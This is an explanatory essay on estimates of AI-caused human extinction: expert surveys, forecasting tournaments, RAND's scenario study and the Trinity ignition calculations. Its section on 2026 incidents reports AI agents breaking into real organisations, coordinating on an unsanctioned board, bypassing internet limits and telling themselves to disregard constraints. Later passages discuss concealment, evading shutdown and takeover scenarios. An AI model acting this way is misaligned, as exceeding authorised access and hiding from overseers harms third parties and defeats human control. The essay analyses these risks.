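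*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of the opposite bias, because expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The December 2024 sample probably also under-represents the leading AI companies, which publish less in academic venues than they used to. Interviews can't easily fill this gap. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has released conversations with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about half and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. But Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts, and admits that safety staff and people with something to say are over-represented.

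A bigger problem for estimating extinction risk is that AI Impacts asked about existential catastrophe, not extinction alone. It concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% or 10% refers to everyone dying. Several respondents wrote in that they had other outcomes in mind, which is some evidence that the share is low.

Researchers also draw different policy conclusions from their estimates. In the later survey, 34% said a faster pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 29% chose the current pace and 34% a slower one. Since 51% put the risk at 10% or more, at least one researcher in six seems to hold that estimate without preferring a slower pace. Portfolio reports that support for more safety research was much broader, at 72%. It also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk, unprompted, as their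 main concern. A researcher can consistently think the risk is substantial and still worry more about something else.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included questions about extinction. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusual accuracy on short-run questions. Most of the others specialized in particular dangers or in existential risk generally. Participants applied or were invited, so the tournament has no response rate comparable to a survey's. They made forecasts alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their numbers.

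The organisers asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, counting humanity as extinct if its population fell below 5,000. The median answer was 0.38% among superforecasters (The Irish Times) and 3% among AI specialists. General experts on existential risk gave the highest median of any group, 4.75% (Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). In nearly every group, individual answers ranged from 0% to about 75%.

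The superforecasters also gave a 2.1% chance to an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Dividing their median for extinction by this figure is crude, but it suggests that they saw less than a one-in-five chance that such a catastrophe would kill virtually everyone. Much of their optimism about extinction therefore comes from expecting humanity to survive even a catastrophe of this size.

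Since nobody can score a forecast of extinction, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting the forecasts of other groups. People who do this well also tend to make more accurate short-term forecasts. It is unclear whether the same holds for forecasts that run to 2100, since some participants may be good at predicting other people's opinions but not events that far ahead.

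Some participants later complained about the quality of the debate in comments on the blog Astral Codex Ten. One said the organisers had apparently classed him as a superforecaster although he wasn't one, and that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. Another said that most of the worried camp had a shallow understanding of machine learning. A biologist with little to add on AI questions admitted to copying the prevailing forecast. These are unverified recollections from people who chose to comment. If copying was common, the medians reflect fewer independent judgements than there were participants.

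Small probabilities are also hard to estimate. The same research programme ran the experiment in which asking for "1-in-X" odds drastically lowered the public's estimate. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents made a similar mistake. A researcher who believed the risk was one in a million, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. If respondents had made this mistake, those who had thought a lot about the subject would be expected to give lower estimates, but they give similar or somewhat higher ones. This is a reasonable defence of a median of 5%. It is a weaker defence of the superforecasters' 0.38%, because the difference between 0.4% and 0.01% is hard to grasp intuitively, yet it changes the expected loss by a factor of 40.

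### Why the two camps stayed apart

Poor engagement may have been why the tournament failed to bring participants' views closer together. The institute tested this in a smaller study that put far more effort into getting each side to understand the other. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median estimate was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

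Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants then looked for cruxes, which were questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find an AI system capable of copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Based on how the participants expected to react, even the answer to this question would close only about one point of the 20-point gap on average.

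The two groups disagreed mostly about what happens after AI becomes very capable, not about the next few years, and they started from different assumptions. The sceptics emphasised that large changes are usually slow and that humanity has survived so far, and they wanted strong evidence before expecting anything different. The worried group thought humanity's record of survival would be a poor guide once it faced a more intelligent competitor. Because they disagreed about who had to prove what, an argument that one side found unanswerable might barely persuade the other.

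The two groups' forecasts were much closer on a question that covered a longer period and more outcomes. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. One of the sceptics has since emphasised on Astral Codex Ten that the group regarded even a risk of 0.1% to 1% as frighteningly high. A politician who quoted the 0.12% as the sceptics' judgement that AI is safe would be misreporting their view.

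In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues extended the search for cruxes by interviewing 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters and writing 75 forecasting questions whose answers would be informative about AI risk. They looked for events to which a worried person and a sceptic assign different probabilities, and which would change what each believes about the final catastrophe. Ordinary milestones in AI performance often make poor questions because they lack at least one of these properties.

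### Forecasts of disasters that people can count

Other projects forecast harms short of extinction, which people would be alive to record. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which Tetlock is also involved, uses AI systems to estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. Tim Harford, an economist who writes for the Financial Times, described it in September 2026. The systems put the chance of the largest loss at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause at 8.5% by 2050.

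The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, in which forecasters considered two possible futures. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert gives a 0.08% chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures for the same years are 1%, 5% and 10%.

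The AI systems' forecasts are compatible with this range, but that is weak confirmation. Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers varied five times as much. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks they are probably repeating published human opinion. Harford's piece doesn't explain how the Outlook's systems reach their numbers, so they could be doing the same. People can at least check AI forecasts of ordinary events against results, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its benchmark, ForecastBench.

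The smaller disasters are the useful part of the design because forecasters can learn from whether they occur within a few years. Suppose one theory implies that AI will cause a disaster with a thousand deaths about once every five years, another implies once every 50 years, and a government finds them equally plausible. If disasters occur at random at those rates, the probability of five years without one is 37% under the first theory and 90% under the second. Five years without a disaster should therefore lower the government's credence in the first theory from 50% to 29%, while at least one disaster in that time should raise it to 87%, a larger change.

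The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's figure was 35%. The forecasters mostly expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A power failure that killed 50 people would show that companies install unreliable software in dangerous places, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence could escape control and kill everybody.

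### The record on AI progress

Part of the forecasters' reasoning, their expectations of AI progress, can already be checked, and they badly underestimated one result. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the tournament's superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and its domain experts 8.6%.

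Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts have repeatedly moved their forecasts earlier. Their median date for a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. Forecasters who use their evidence well should be as likely to move the date later as earlier, so a run of revisions in one direction suggests that the early estimates were too late. The answers also depend heavily on wording. In the latest survey, the median date for the automation of every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task, although the two achievements sound almost the same.

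The experts gave the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so it was 3.7 times as likely on the experts' forecast. Someone who initially trusted the two groups equally would now give the experts' judgement of AI progress a weight of nearly 80%. But the result is limited evidence about the 0.38% chance of extinction, because it comes from a single question, which people remember for its surprising answer, and that question tests only judgement of AI progress.

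The probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. Forecasters who underestimate AI progress will set the first chance too low. If the superforecasters had put it at 50%, raising it to 100% would double their extinction forecast from 0.38% to 0.76%. For the same correction to bring their forecast up to the AI specialists' 3%, they would have to have put it at about 13%. Most of the gap must therefore come from different estimates of the second chance, unless the superforecasters thought powerful AI was very unlikely to arrive by 2100.

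The two factors are partly linked, because fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. Optimists and pessimists on the expert panel agreed about this, and their estimates of the chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2100 are five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. Multiplying the forecasters' 0.38% by five gives 1.9%. This correction is very rough, because the fivefold increase comes from different people and concerns deaths on a smaller scale than extinction, but it seems closer to the right size than ignoring the forecasters' mistakes or discarding their views.

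Superforecasters earn good scores on elections and wars partly by expecting the world to change slowly. The Olympiad result suggests that this habit serves them badly with AI. They may have relied on it again when judging whether people would keep AI under control, though this is harder to measure. However, skill at mathematics is far from the ability to kill eight billion people, and forecasters who misjudge how fast a technology will advance may still be right about humanity's ability to survive.

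### The case against quoting p(doom)

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher and author of *Prophecy* (2026), thinks the forecasts reflect the forecasters more than the world. She contrasts a 2023 group of nine forecasters, who gave a 30.5% chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200, with the superforecasters, who gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. The Irish Times quotes her as saying that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless".

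Véliz's comparison exaggerates the disagreement, since one forecast covers an extra century and doesn't require everyone to die. Still, forecasters with good records differ by large factors. *This 25% forecast is an order of magnitude different*, a comment on an online forum, contrasts a 25% forecast from Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group, with 2–2.5% on Metaculus. Véliz also says the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is a sensible opinion, but not one that someone entirely clueless about the probability could hold.

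She also objects to how such forecasts affect the public. Frightened people may become paralysed, or may hand power to undeserving people who promise safety, and she suspects that some people give these figures partly as marketing. An accurate forecast could do the same damage, so her objection is to how people use p(doom) and doesn't settle whether a given estimate is too high. She thinks people create the future, and that predicting it tends to hide this.

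Some members of the expert panel doubted that an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Like Carlsmith's estimate, their low probabilities already account for a government response.

Shendruk argues that averaging many baseless numbers only yields another baseless number. This is correct if the participants have no relevant knowledge or have all read the same few arguments, but too strong if they know different relevant things, because averaging can then combine what they know.

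Harford is more interested in what purpose these estimates serve. Tetlock improved forecasting by having people predict a definite event by a deadline, then waiting to see whether it happened. Harford points out that waiting is not a satisfactory way to test predictions of human extinction. He thinks many predictions serve as small talk or a bid for attention, and suspects that swapping p(doom) figures may be a way to avoid serious conversations about regulating AI.

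AI Impacts responds that policy rests on guesses anyway, and argues that the surveys refuted the common assumption that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously. It doesn't want officials to act on the exact figures, and says that more dedicated analysis is often the better response. Most of the objections don't undermine its claim about opinion within the field, which only requires the surveys to have measured that opinion accurately.

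Forecasting research is also moving towards questions whose answers can be checked. Bloomberg, in an analysis that Insider.gr reprinted in Greek, called the Forecasting Research Institute's panel the best attempt it knew of, because the institute measures the forecasters' accuracy over time. Harford likewise sees an advantage in forecasting losses small enough to observe. A forecaster's record on cybercrime or mathematics doesn't establish their accuracy on extinction, but it could show whether they understand AI or have been lucky.

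Harford's best example suggests that even good forecasting scores might not be enough. Planners at a large maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their forecasts may have been perfectly accurate, but the planners had not considered that the power might end up in laptops and games consoles, which their company didn't make. A government with a reliable estimate of the probability of extinction would be in a similar position if it had no idea how extinction might happen.

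## Extinction scenarios tested against physical constraints and observed AI behaviour

In 2025 three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to work out how AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* he explains that they doubted probability forecasts were much use to policymakers, so they asked whether an AI that tried to exterminate humanity could succeed, not whether it would try.

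*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". The team then tried to disprove this using three dangers commonly called existential: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change. Only the death of every human counted as extinction. This was a real test, because one convincing scenario would have refuted the hypothesis. But the word "conclusively" tilts the test towards a reassuring answer, since a scenario can be a serious danger long before anyone can show that it would work.

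### Three methods and four requirements

Nuclear war looked the least likely of the three scenarios to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, Vermeer's team at RAND expected some people to survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter, because humans are numerous and widely spread. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. The CNN report on Scripps News mentions in passing that nuclear weapons are generally understood to be capable of killing off all human life, but the RAND team's assessment deserves more weight because they give reasons for it.

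The team also looked at how an AI might cause a launch. A government could give it a part in nuclear decisions, it could deceive the officials who make them, or it could gain unauthorized control of the systems. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* quotes RAND as saying that strict safeguards prevent this "at present", but that this could change. RAND's reassurance about nuclear weapons therefore depends partly on the size of the arsenals, which changes slowly, and partly on safeguards that a government could weaken in a few years.

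Vermeer's team found pathogens a plausible extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 830,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To push the population below 5,000, the threshold in the 2022 forecasting tournament, a disease would have to kill 99.99994%. RAND thought an engineered attack might kill almost everyone, but some communities would cut themselves off. The AI would have to find and kill them too, after the people who keep power stations and data centres running had died or gone into hiding. The team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and didn't rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

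Deliberately heating the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone would not be enough, because survivors could move towards the poles. But industry can make much more potent greenhouse gases, and RAND concluded that enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. Somebody would have to organise very large-scale production and hide it from international monitoring. RAND called this "a true extinction threat", but admitted that it was unclear what AI would contribute.

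They also considered combinations of methods. Survivors of one attack would be easier to kill with another, and a small remaining population might not survive the next natural disaster. Judging each method separately therefore understates the danger, though nobody has shown by how much.

RAND derived from the three cases four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would need to have extinction as its objective and gain control of the relevant physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would also need to persuade or deceive people, both to get their help and to avoid detection, and to keep working after the humans who maintain it had gone. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any of these would fail. Vermeer adds that somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

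The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), which draws on Vermeer's work, reports that his team thought extinction threats should probably be ruled out. This is hard to reconcile with a study that left the pathogen scenario open and described the heating scenario as a true threat. A fairer summary is that killing everyone is far harder than killing most people, and that none of the three methods would cause extinction unless someone was trying to.

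### Does anyone have to intend extinction?

Researchers worried about AI extinction risk dispute RAND's first requirement, the objective to cause extinction, more than any other. A person could supply that objective by misusing an AI that is not itself hostile. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates scenarios involving misuse or accidents from those in which AI systems adopt goals that clash with human interests. Soares goes further and argues that nobody needs to intend extinction. He expects escaped AIs to make the world uninhabitable for humans if they have no concern for people and any goal that more computers would help them achieve.

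In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible might eventually use up the Earth, without any hostility towards humans. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also argues that catastrophe requires neither hostility nor consciousness, and that it could come from organisational failure or competition between developers as well as from a misaligned system.

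These are arguments, not observations, but they expose a limit in RAND's reasoning. The three methods require intent because someone has to hide the preparations or hunt down the survivors. We can infer little from this about machines that make the planet uninhabitable as a by-product of industrial growth. But growth on that scale would require far more of the physical capabilities on RAND's list, since machines would have to build power plants, factories and more machines without human help.

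Soares sees Elon Musk's planned self-replicating robots as a step in this direction, and expects people to pass the point of no return without noticing. Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for starting to sell the robots. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving as bodies for hostile AI, although it expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings.

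The Existential Risk Observatory makes a different criticism in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that an AI could take control first and deal with any survivors later. It cites the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million people. A reply to a sceptical reader beneath the essay adds that an AI in control would have unlimited time and could make people do the killing.

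If this is right, isolated survivors, the hardest constraint RAND identified, matter much less. But most of the Dutch outlived the occupation. The example shows that a conqueror can gain control with little effort, which is relevant to existential catastrophe, but showing that extinction would follow requires a further argument. The Dutch also surrendered to an army that was already in their country, whereas an AI would first have to acquire something equivalent.

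The sceptics know most about how software would acquire physical power. Xing compares making a working pathogen to building a Lego model without instructions, where one piece out of order ruins the model, and points out that drug design would be easy if a good idea were enough. He also notes that information about chemical weapons is freely available, yet the weapons are rare because laws and supply controls work. Khlaaf says that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet. She gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that someone had to carry into Iranian nuclear facilities on a physical drive before it could damage them.

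Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, replies that people already ask AI systems which laboratory experiments to run, so a much more strategic system could trick someone into making something dangerous. Soares thinks an AI with access to an automated laboratory might not even need to deceive a person. Stuxnet fits Larsen's answer as well as Khlaaf's objection, because the isolation failed once a person carried the worm inside. Xing's point about trial and error still applies, because some of a deceived helper's experiments would fail, and each failure would give someone a chance to notice.

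### A method that nobody can foresee

Vermeer says of extinction forecasts that "they’re better understood as prophecies", because they all depend on critical, untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. Khlaaf similarly demands falsifiability. But predictions of doom can be proved wrong if they are specific enough. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, likens the AI warnings to the population forecasts of half a century ago, such as Paul Ehrlich's prophecy that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. Readers could check Ehrlich's prediction because he named a mechanism and a decade.

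Soares and others who share his view decline to name a mechanism. They expect an AI that improves itself to find methods beyond human imagination, so they think asking how it would seize nuclear weapons misses the point. Soares has in mind "the sort of AI that does not need to take our nukes". Coxon has written that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also gives a practical reason for the vagueness, which is that people who worry about a sudden loss of control mostly want to prevent superintelligence or to align it, and so put less effort into concrete scenarios and risk models. Those priorities are reasonable, but they give the kind of legislator Xing imagines very little to examine.

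The argument that a superior AI would defeat humanity, even if we cannot predict how, is usually illustrated with chess. A beginner can be confident of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it. The beginner knows this from the record of such games, and also because chess gives a stronger player many ways to win. In noughts and crosses, anyone who has learned the game can force a draw against any opponent. The argument therefore also has to assume that the physical world gives a superior intelligence enough ways to defeat eight billion people who start with control of nearly everything.

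The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts this premise because he holds that any intelligent system is limited by what it can learn through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that newer models are plainly more intelligent than older ones and will at some point pass humans, and that his argument needs only this. His reply answers a doubt about whether AI will overtake people, but it is less effective against the point about experiments, because a very intelligent system might still have to wait for cells to grow or for a factory to be built.

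History partly supports both the worry that AI could cause extinction in a way nobody has foreseen and the view that physical constraints would slow it down. In 1900 nobody could have put nuclear weapons on a list of ways to destroy a city, so a list of extinction scenarios drawn up in 2025 is probably incomplete too. But building the bomb took decades of experiments and some enormous factories.

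Gary Marcus argues that most AI insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields it would come from (Talking Points Memo, *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*). Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar of security policy, makes much the same point about AI people's knowledge of nuclear weapons. Such knowledge matters even if the method of extinction can't be foreseen, because someone has to judge how much room biology, chemistry and engineering leave for surprises, and specialists in those fields are better placed to do that.

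Suppose someone gives a 10% probability to the claim that a superintelligence could kill everyone. They think analysts would have a 90% chance of finding no conclusive method if the claim is true, and would certainly find none if it is false. After a search like RAND's finds none, their estimate should fall from 10% to 9.1%. If they had thought analysts had a 50% chance of finding a method if the claim is true, it should fall to 5.3%. Unforeseeability therefore limits how far RAND's negative result should lower an estimate, but it can never raise the estimate. Because the missing method is evidence against the claim, it is a mistake to cite it as a sign of how clever the AI will be.

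Only the last step of the extinction claim is hidden, so the claim as a whole can still be tested. Soares's argument also requires AI to become far more capable than people, in the physical world as well as in software, to pursue aims that conflict with human survival, and to escape every attempt to stop it. People can look for evidence on all of these. Larsen has helped by publishing detailed scenarios, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, though CNN complains that even his most optimistic one ends with machines taking over at some vague point. It would be a problem if events contradicted the early steps and forecasters were still as confident in the conclusion.

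### Several chances to intervene

Another objection is that even if somebody builds a dangerous AI, society would get several chances to stop it. Its developers might catch it in testing or cut off its access to computers. A supplier might refuse a suspicious order, and health agencies might contain an outbreak. Each of RAND's four requirements is something people could look for and block.

If there were five such chances, each independent and 70% likely to succeed, an AI would get past all five only 0.24% of the time. But they are probably not independent, for the same reason that Nate Silver's six-stage forecast went wrong. An AI that can deceive its developers can probably deceive an inspector too. In the extreme case, where any AI that passes the first check passes them all, the figure is 30%. The range from 0.24% to 30% is about as wide as the gap between the sceptics and the worried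 specialists in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, so much of that dispute could be about how closely the safeguards depend on one another.

The chances are also less useful if nobody has prepared to use them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, including Vermeer, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants responded to a fictional robot insurgency. The participants stressed that success depended on what governments had built beforehand, and gave priority to rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan. Developers may also hesitate, and Axios points to pressure from investors and to rival models, some of them free with openly available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Once such a model is on thousands of private computers, its maker cannot switch it off.

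### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

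At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In September, an OpenAI agent in a training run bypassed limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI also said it had found an unreleased model telling itself to "disregard its normal constraints", Scripps News reports.

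Sceptics blame the people in charge of the AI systems. The Los Angeles Times column says OpenAI deliberately disabled software guardrails that would have prevented the July attack, and insists that such systems remain under their handlers' control. It quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who thinks talk of rogue agents escaping their cages misleads the public, and that the fault lies with humans who failed to make the tests safe.

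Mitchell is probably right about responsibility and about the metaphors, but the column's claim about control is much weaker. OpenAI's own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were probably behind it to 20 July. OpenAI was not controlling its agents in any useful sense if it needed a week to learn what they had done. Switching off guardrails explains why the agents were willing to hack during a hacking test, but not why they chose a real company that nobody had told them to attack.

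The July incident fairly directly supports one premise of the extinction argument, that capable systems sometimes go beyond their instructions and treat other people's property as a means to finishing a task. Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence because testers asked the model to break into systems and mistakenly left real ones within reach, so a model that broke into those may have been doing roughly what it was asked.

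None of the incidents shows that an AI could kill everyone. Breaking into servers falls far short of meeting RAND's requirements, especially the last one, since all these agents ran on computers that people owned, powered and could turn off. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review, says that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

The incidents also don't show whether AI systems would tend to kill people if they could. According to METR, the July agents were trying to understand a scoring system better, which is not a malicious goal. But this does little to answer Soares, who never assumed malice and worries that systems will pursue narrow goals without regard for anyone in the way. To support his argument, he needs evidence of how far systems will go for such a goal. In July they reached an outside company's servers, and nobody knows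 whether they would have stopped if lives had been at stake.

The incidents should change the estimates of people who doubted that AI systems would behave this way much more than the estimates of those who had predicted it. Suppose a sceptic gave a 50% probability to the premise that advanced agents will regularly take serious actions that nobody authorized, and thought a year like 2026 was four times as likely if the premise was true as if it was false. That 50% should rise to 80%. If the premise is one factor in a chain like Carlsmith's and the other factors don't change, the sceptic's estimate of extinction rises in proportion, say from 0.5% to 0.8%. By the same reasoning, someone who already gave the premise 95% should move to 98.7%, and their estimate of extinction would barely change.

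### What would change a reasonable estimate

Further incidents of the same kind would add less and less evidence. It would be more worrying if agents attacked real systems during ordinary use, with every safeguard switched on, or if they kept doing it after their developers had trained them to stop. If much more capable agents stayed within their instructions for a few years, despite plenty of opportunities not to, that would be a reason to lower the estimate.

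Concealment matters even more, because most of the chances to intervene depend on somebody noticing. METR could count the July agents' messages, so the agents had not hidden their activity well. An AI that kept a forbidden project secret for months, or secured its own computing power and kept running after its developers tried to shut it down, would undermine much of the case for expecting society to intervene. That case would be stronger if developers planted deliberately deceptive systems among honest ones and independent inspectors reliably caught them. Good behaviour in ordinary tests becomes less reassuring as models get better at recognising tests, since a safe system and a deceptive one would then both pass. If inspectors could not find a way to tell them apart, Khlaaf's complaint would apply to claims of safety as well as claims of danger.

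Some of the best evidence about the physical constraints would come from peaceful work. If AI systems began designing drugs that nearly always worked at the first attempt, Xing's and Pinker's points about experiment would be much weaker. Robots that could run and repair a power station without staff would make it easier for an AI to meet RAND's requirement that it survive without human maintainers, and a government that gave AI a role in nuclear launch decisions would remove one of the safeguards RAND relied on. If robots and automated laboratories kept needing constant human attention, the constraints would look more durable. Sienicki and Sienicki list society's capacity to recover among the factors that determine severity, so better pandemic surveillance or emergency food supplies should also lower an estimate, even if AI itself stayed the same.

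On 12 September 2026 Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over large parts of the internet in the next six to 12 months. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* accepts that this deserves investigation, but recommends that analysts examine demonstrated capability, likelihood and consequence separately. Other experts told the Associated Press that the internet is too divided for bots to overrun all of it.

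If a takeover on that scale occurred by September 2027 and engineers struggled for weeks to reverse it, that would be strong evidence that AI systems can hold on to resources against human opposition. If nothing like it happened, people should trust Amodei's short-range warnings only slightly less, because he said only that it could happen. He described billions of dollars of damage, and an AI that could do that much harm might still be unable to kill everyone in an isolated village.

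## How earlier catastrophes of unknown probability were assessed

Physicists have several times had to decide whether to run an experiment that somebody thought might destroy the world. Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, they worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Half a century later, critics of particle colliders feared that a collision might consume the Earth. Astronomers face a milder version of the problem when a newly found asteroid might hit Earth. All of these people could calculate from a settled theory, which AI forecasters lack, yet they still disagreed about how to interpret their results.

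### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller asked his colleagues at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air around it. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made more nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to lead the Los Alamos laboratory, reported the concern to his superior, Arthur Compton. Teller recalled on Web of Stories that Compton treated the concern as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb work a separate site.

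Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, examined whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". In a 1991 interview, reprinted in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), he insisted that the answer was clear before the Trinity test. *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) states instead that physicists could not yet rule out ignition. The best-known calculation, in a classified report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the test.

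Konopinski, Marvin and Teller asked whether very hot air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. The gain depends on how many nitrogen nuclei there are, how fast they move, how large a target each presents to the others and how much energy a reaction releases. The loss comes from electrons, which radiate when they pass close to nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so it escapes. Both rates rise in proportion to the density of the air, so their balance depends on temperature.

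Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the heating. They assumed that every collision between nuclei caused a reaction, that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, and that all of this energy stayed nearby to heat the air. The calculated energy losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell to a minimum of about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees.

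"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) showed that a bomb couldn't heat enough air to start a self-sustaining reaction. Fast particles would escape from a small hot region before they could heat it, so the reaction would need a sphere of hot air with a radius of about 57 metres. Heating that much air would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, and the bomb tested in 1945 contained about six kilograms. A hydrogen bomb might come closer, but in a region that large the escaping light would take extra energy from the electrons, which would stop the reaction.

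The report calls its safety factor of 1.6 disquietingly small, but the calculation combined worst-case assumptions. Bethe (1946) gave the public a more realistic comparison. Air or water next to a bomb reaches about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is at 20 million degrees, and even in the star carbon takes millions of years to react. Bethe offered this only as supporting evidence, because the temperatures inside stars also come from theory.

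Neither Bethe's article nor the 1946 report gives a probability of catastrophe. The famous figure comes from a 1959 magazine feature in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, she wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth were more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated chance was slightly less. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.)

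The physicist Adrian Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) reports that he asked Bethe about it in 2000. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". According to Time, Bethe told a Senate committee shortly after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". But in 1976 he wrote that it was impossible and not a question of probability.

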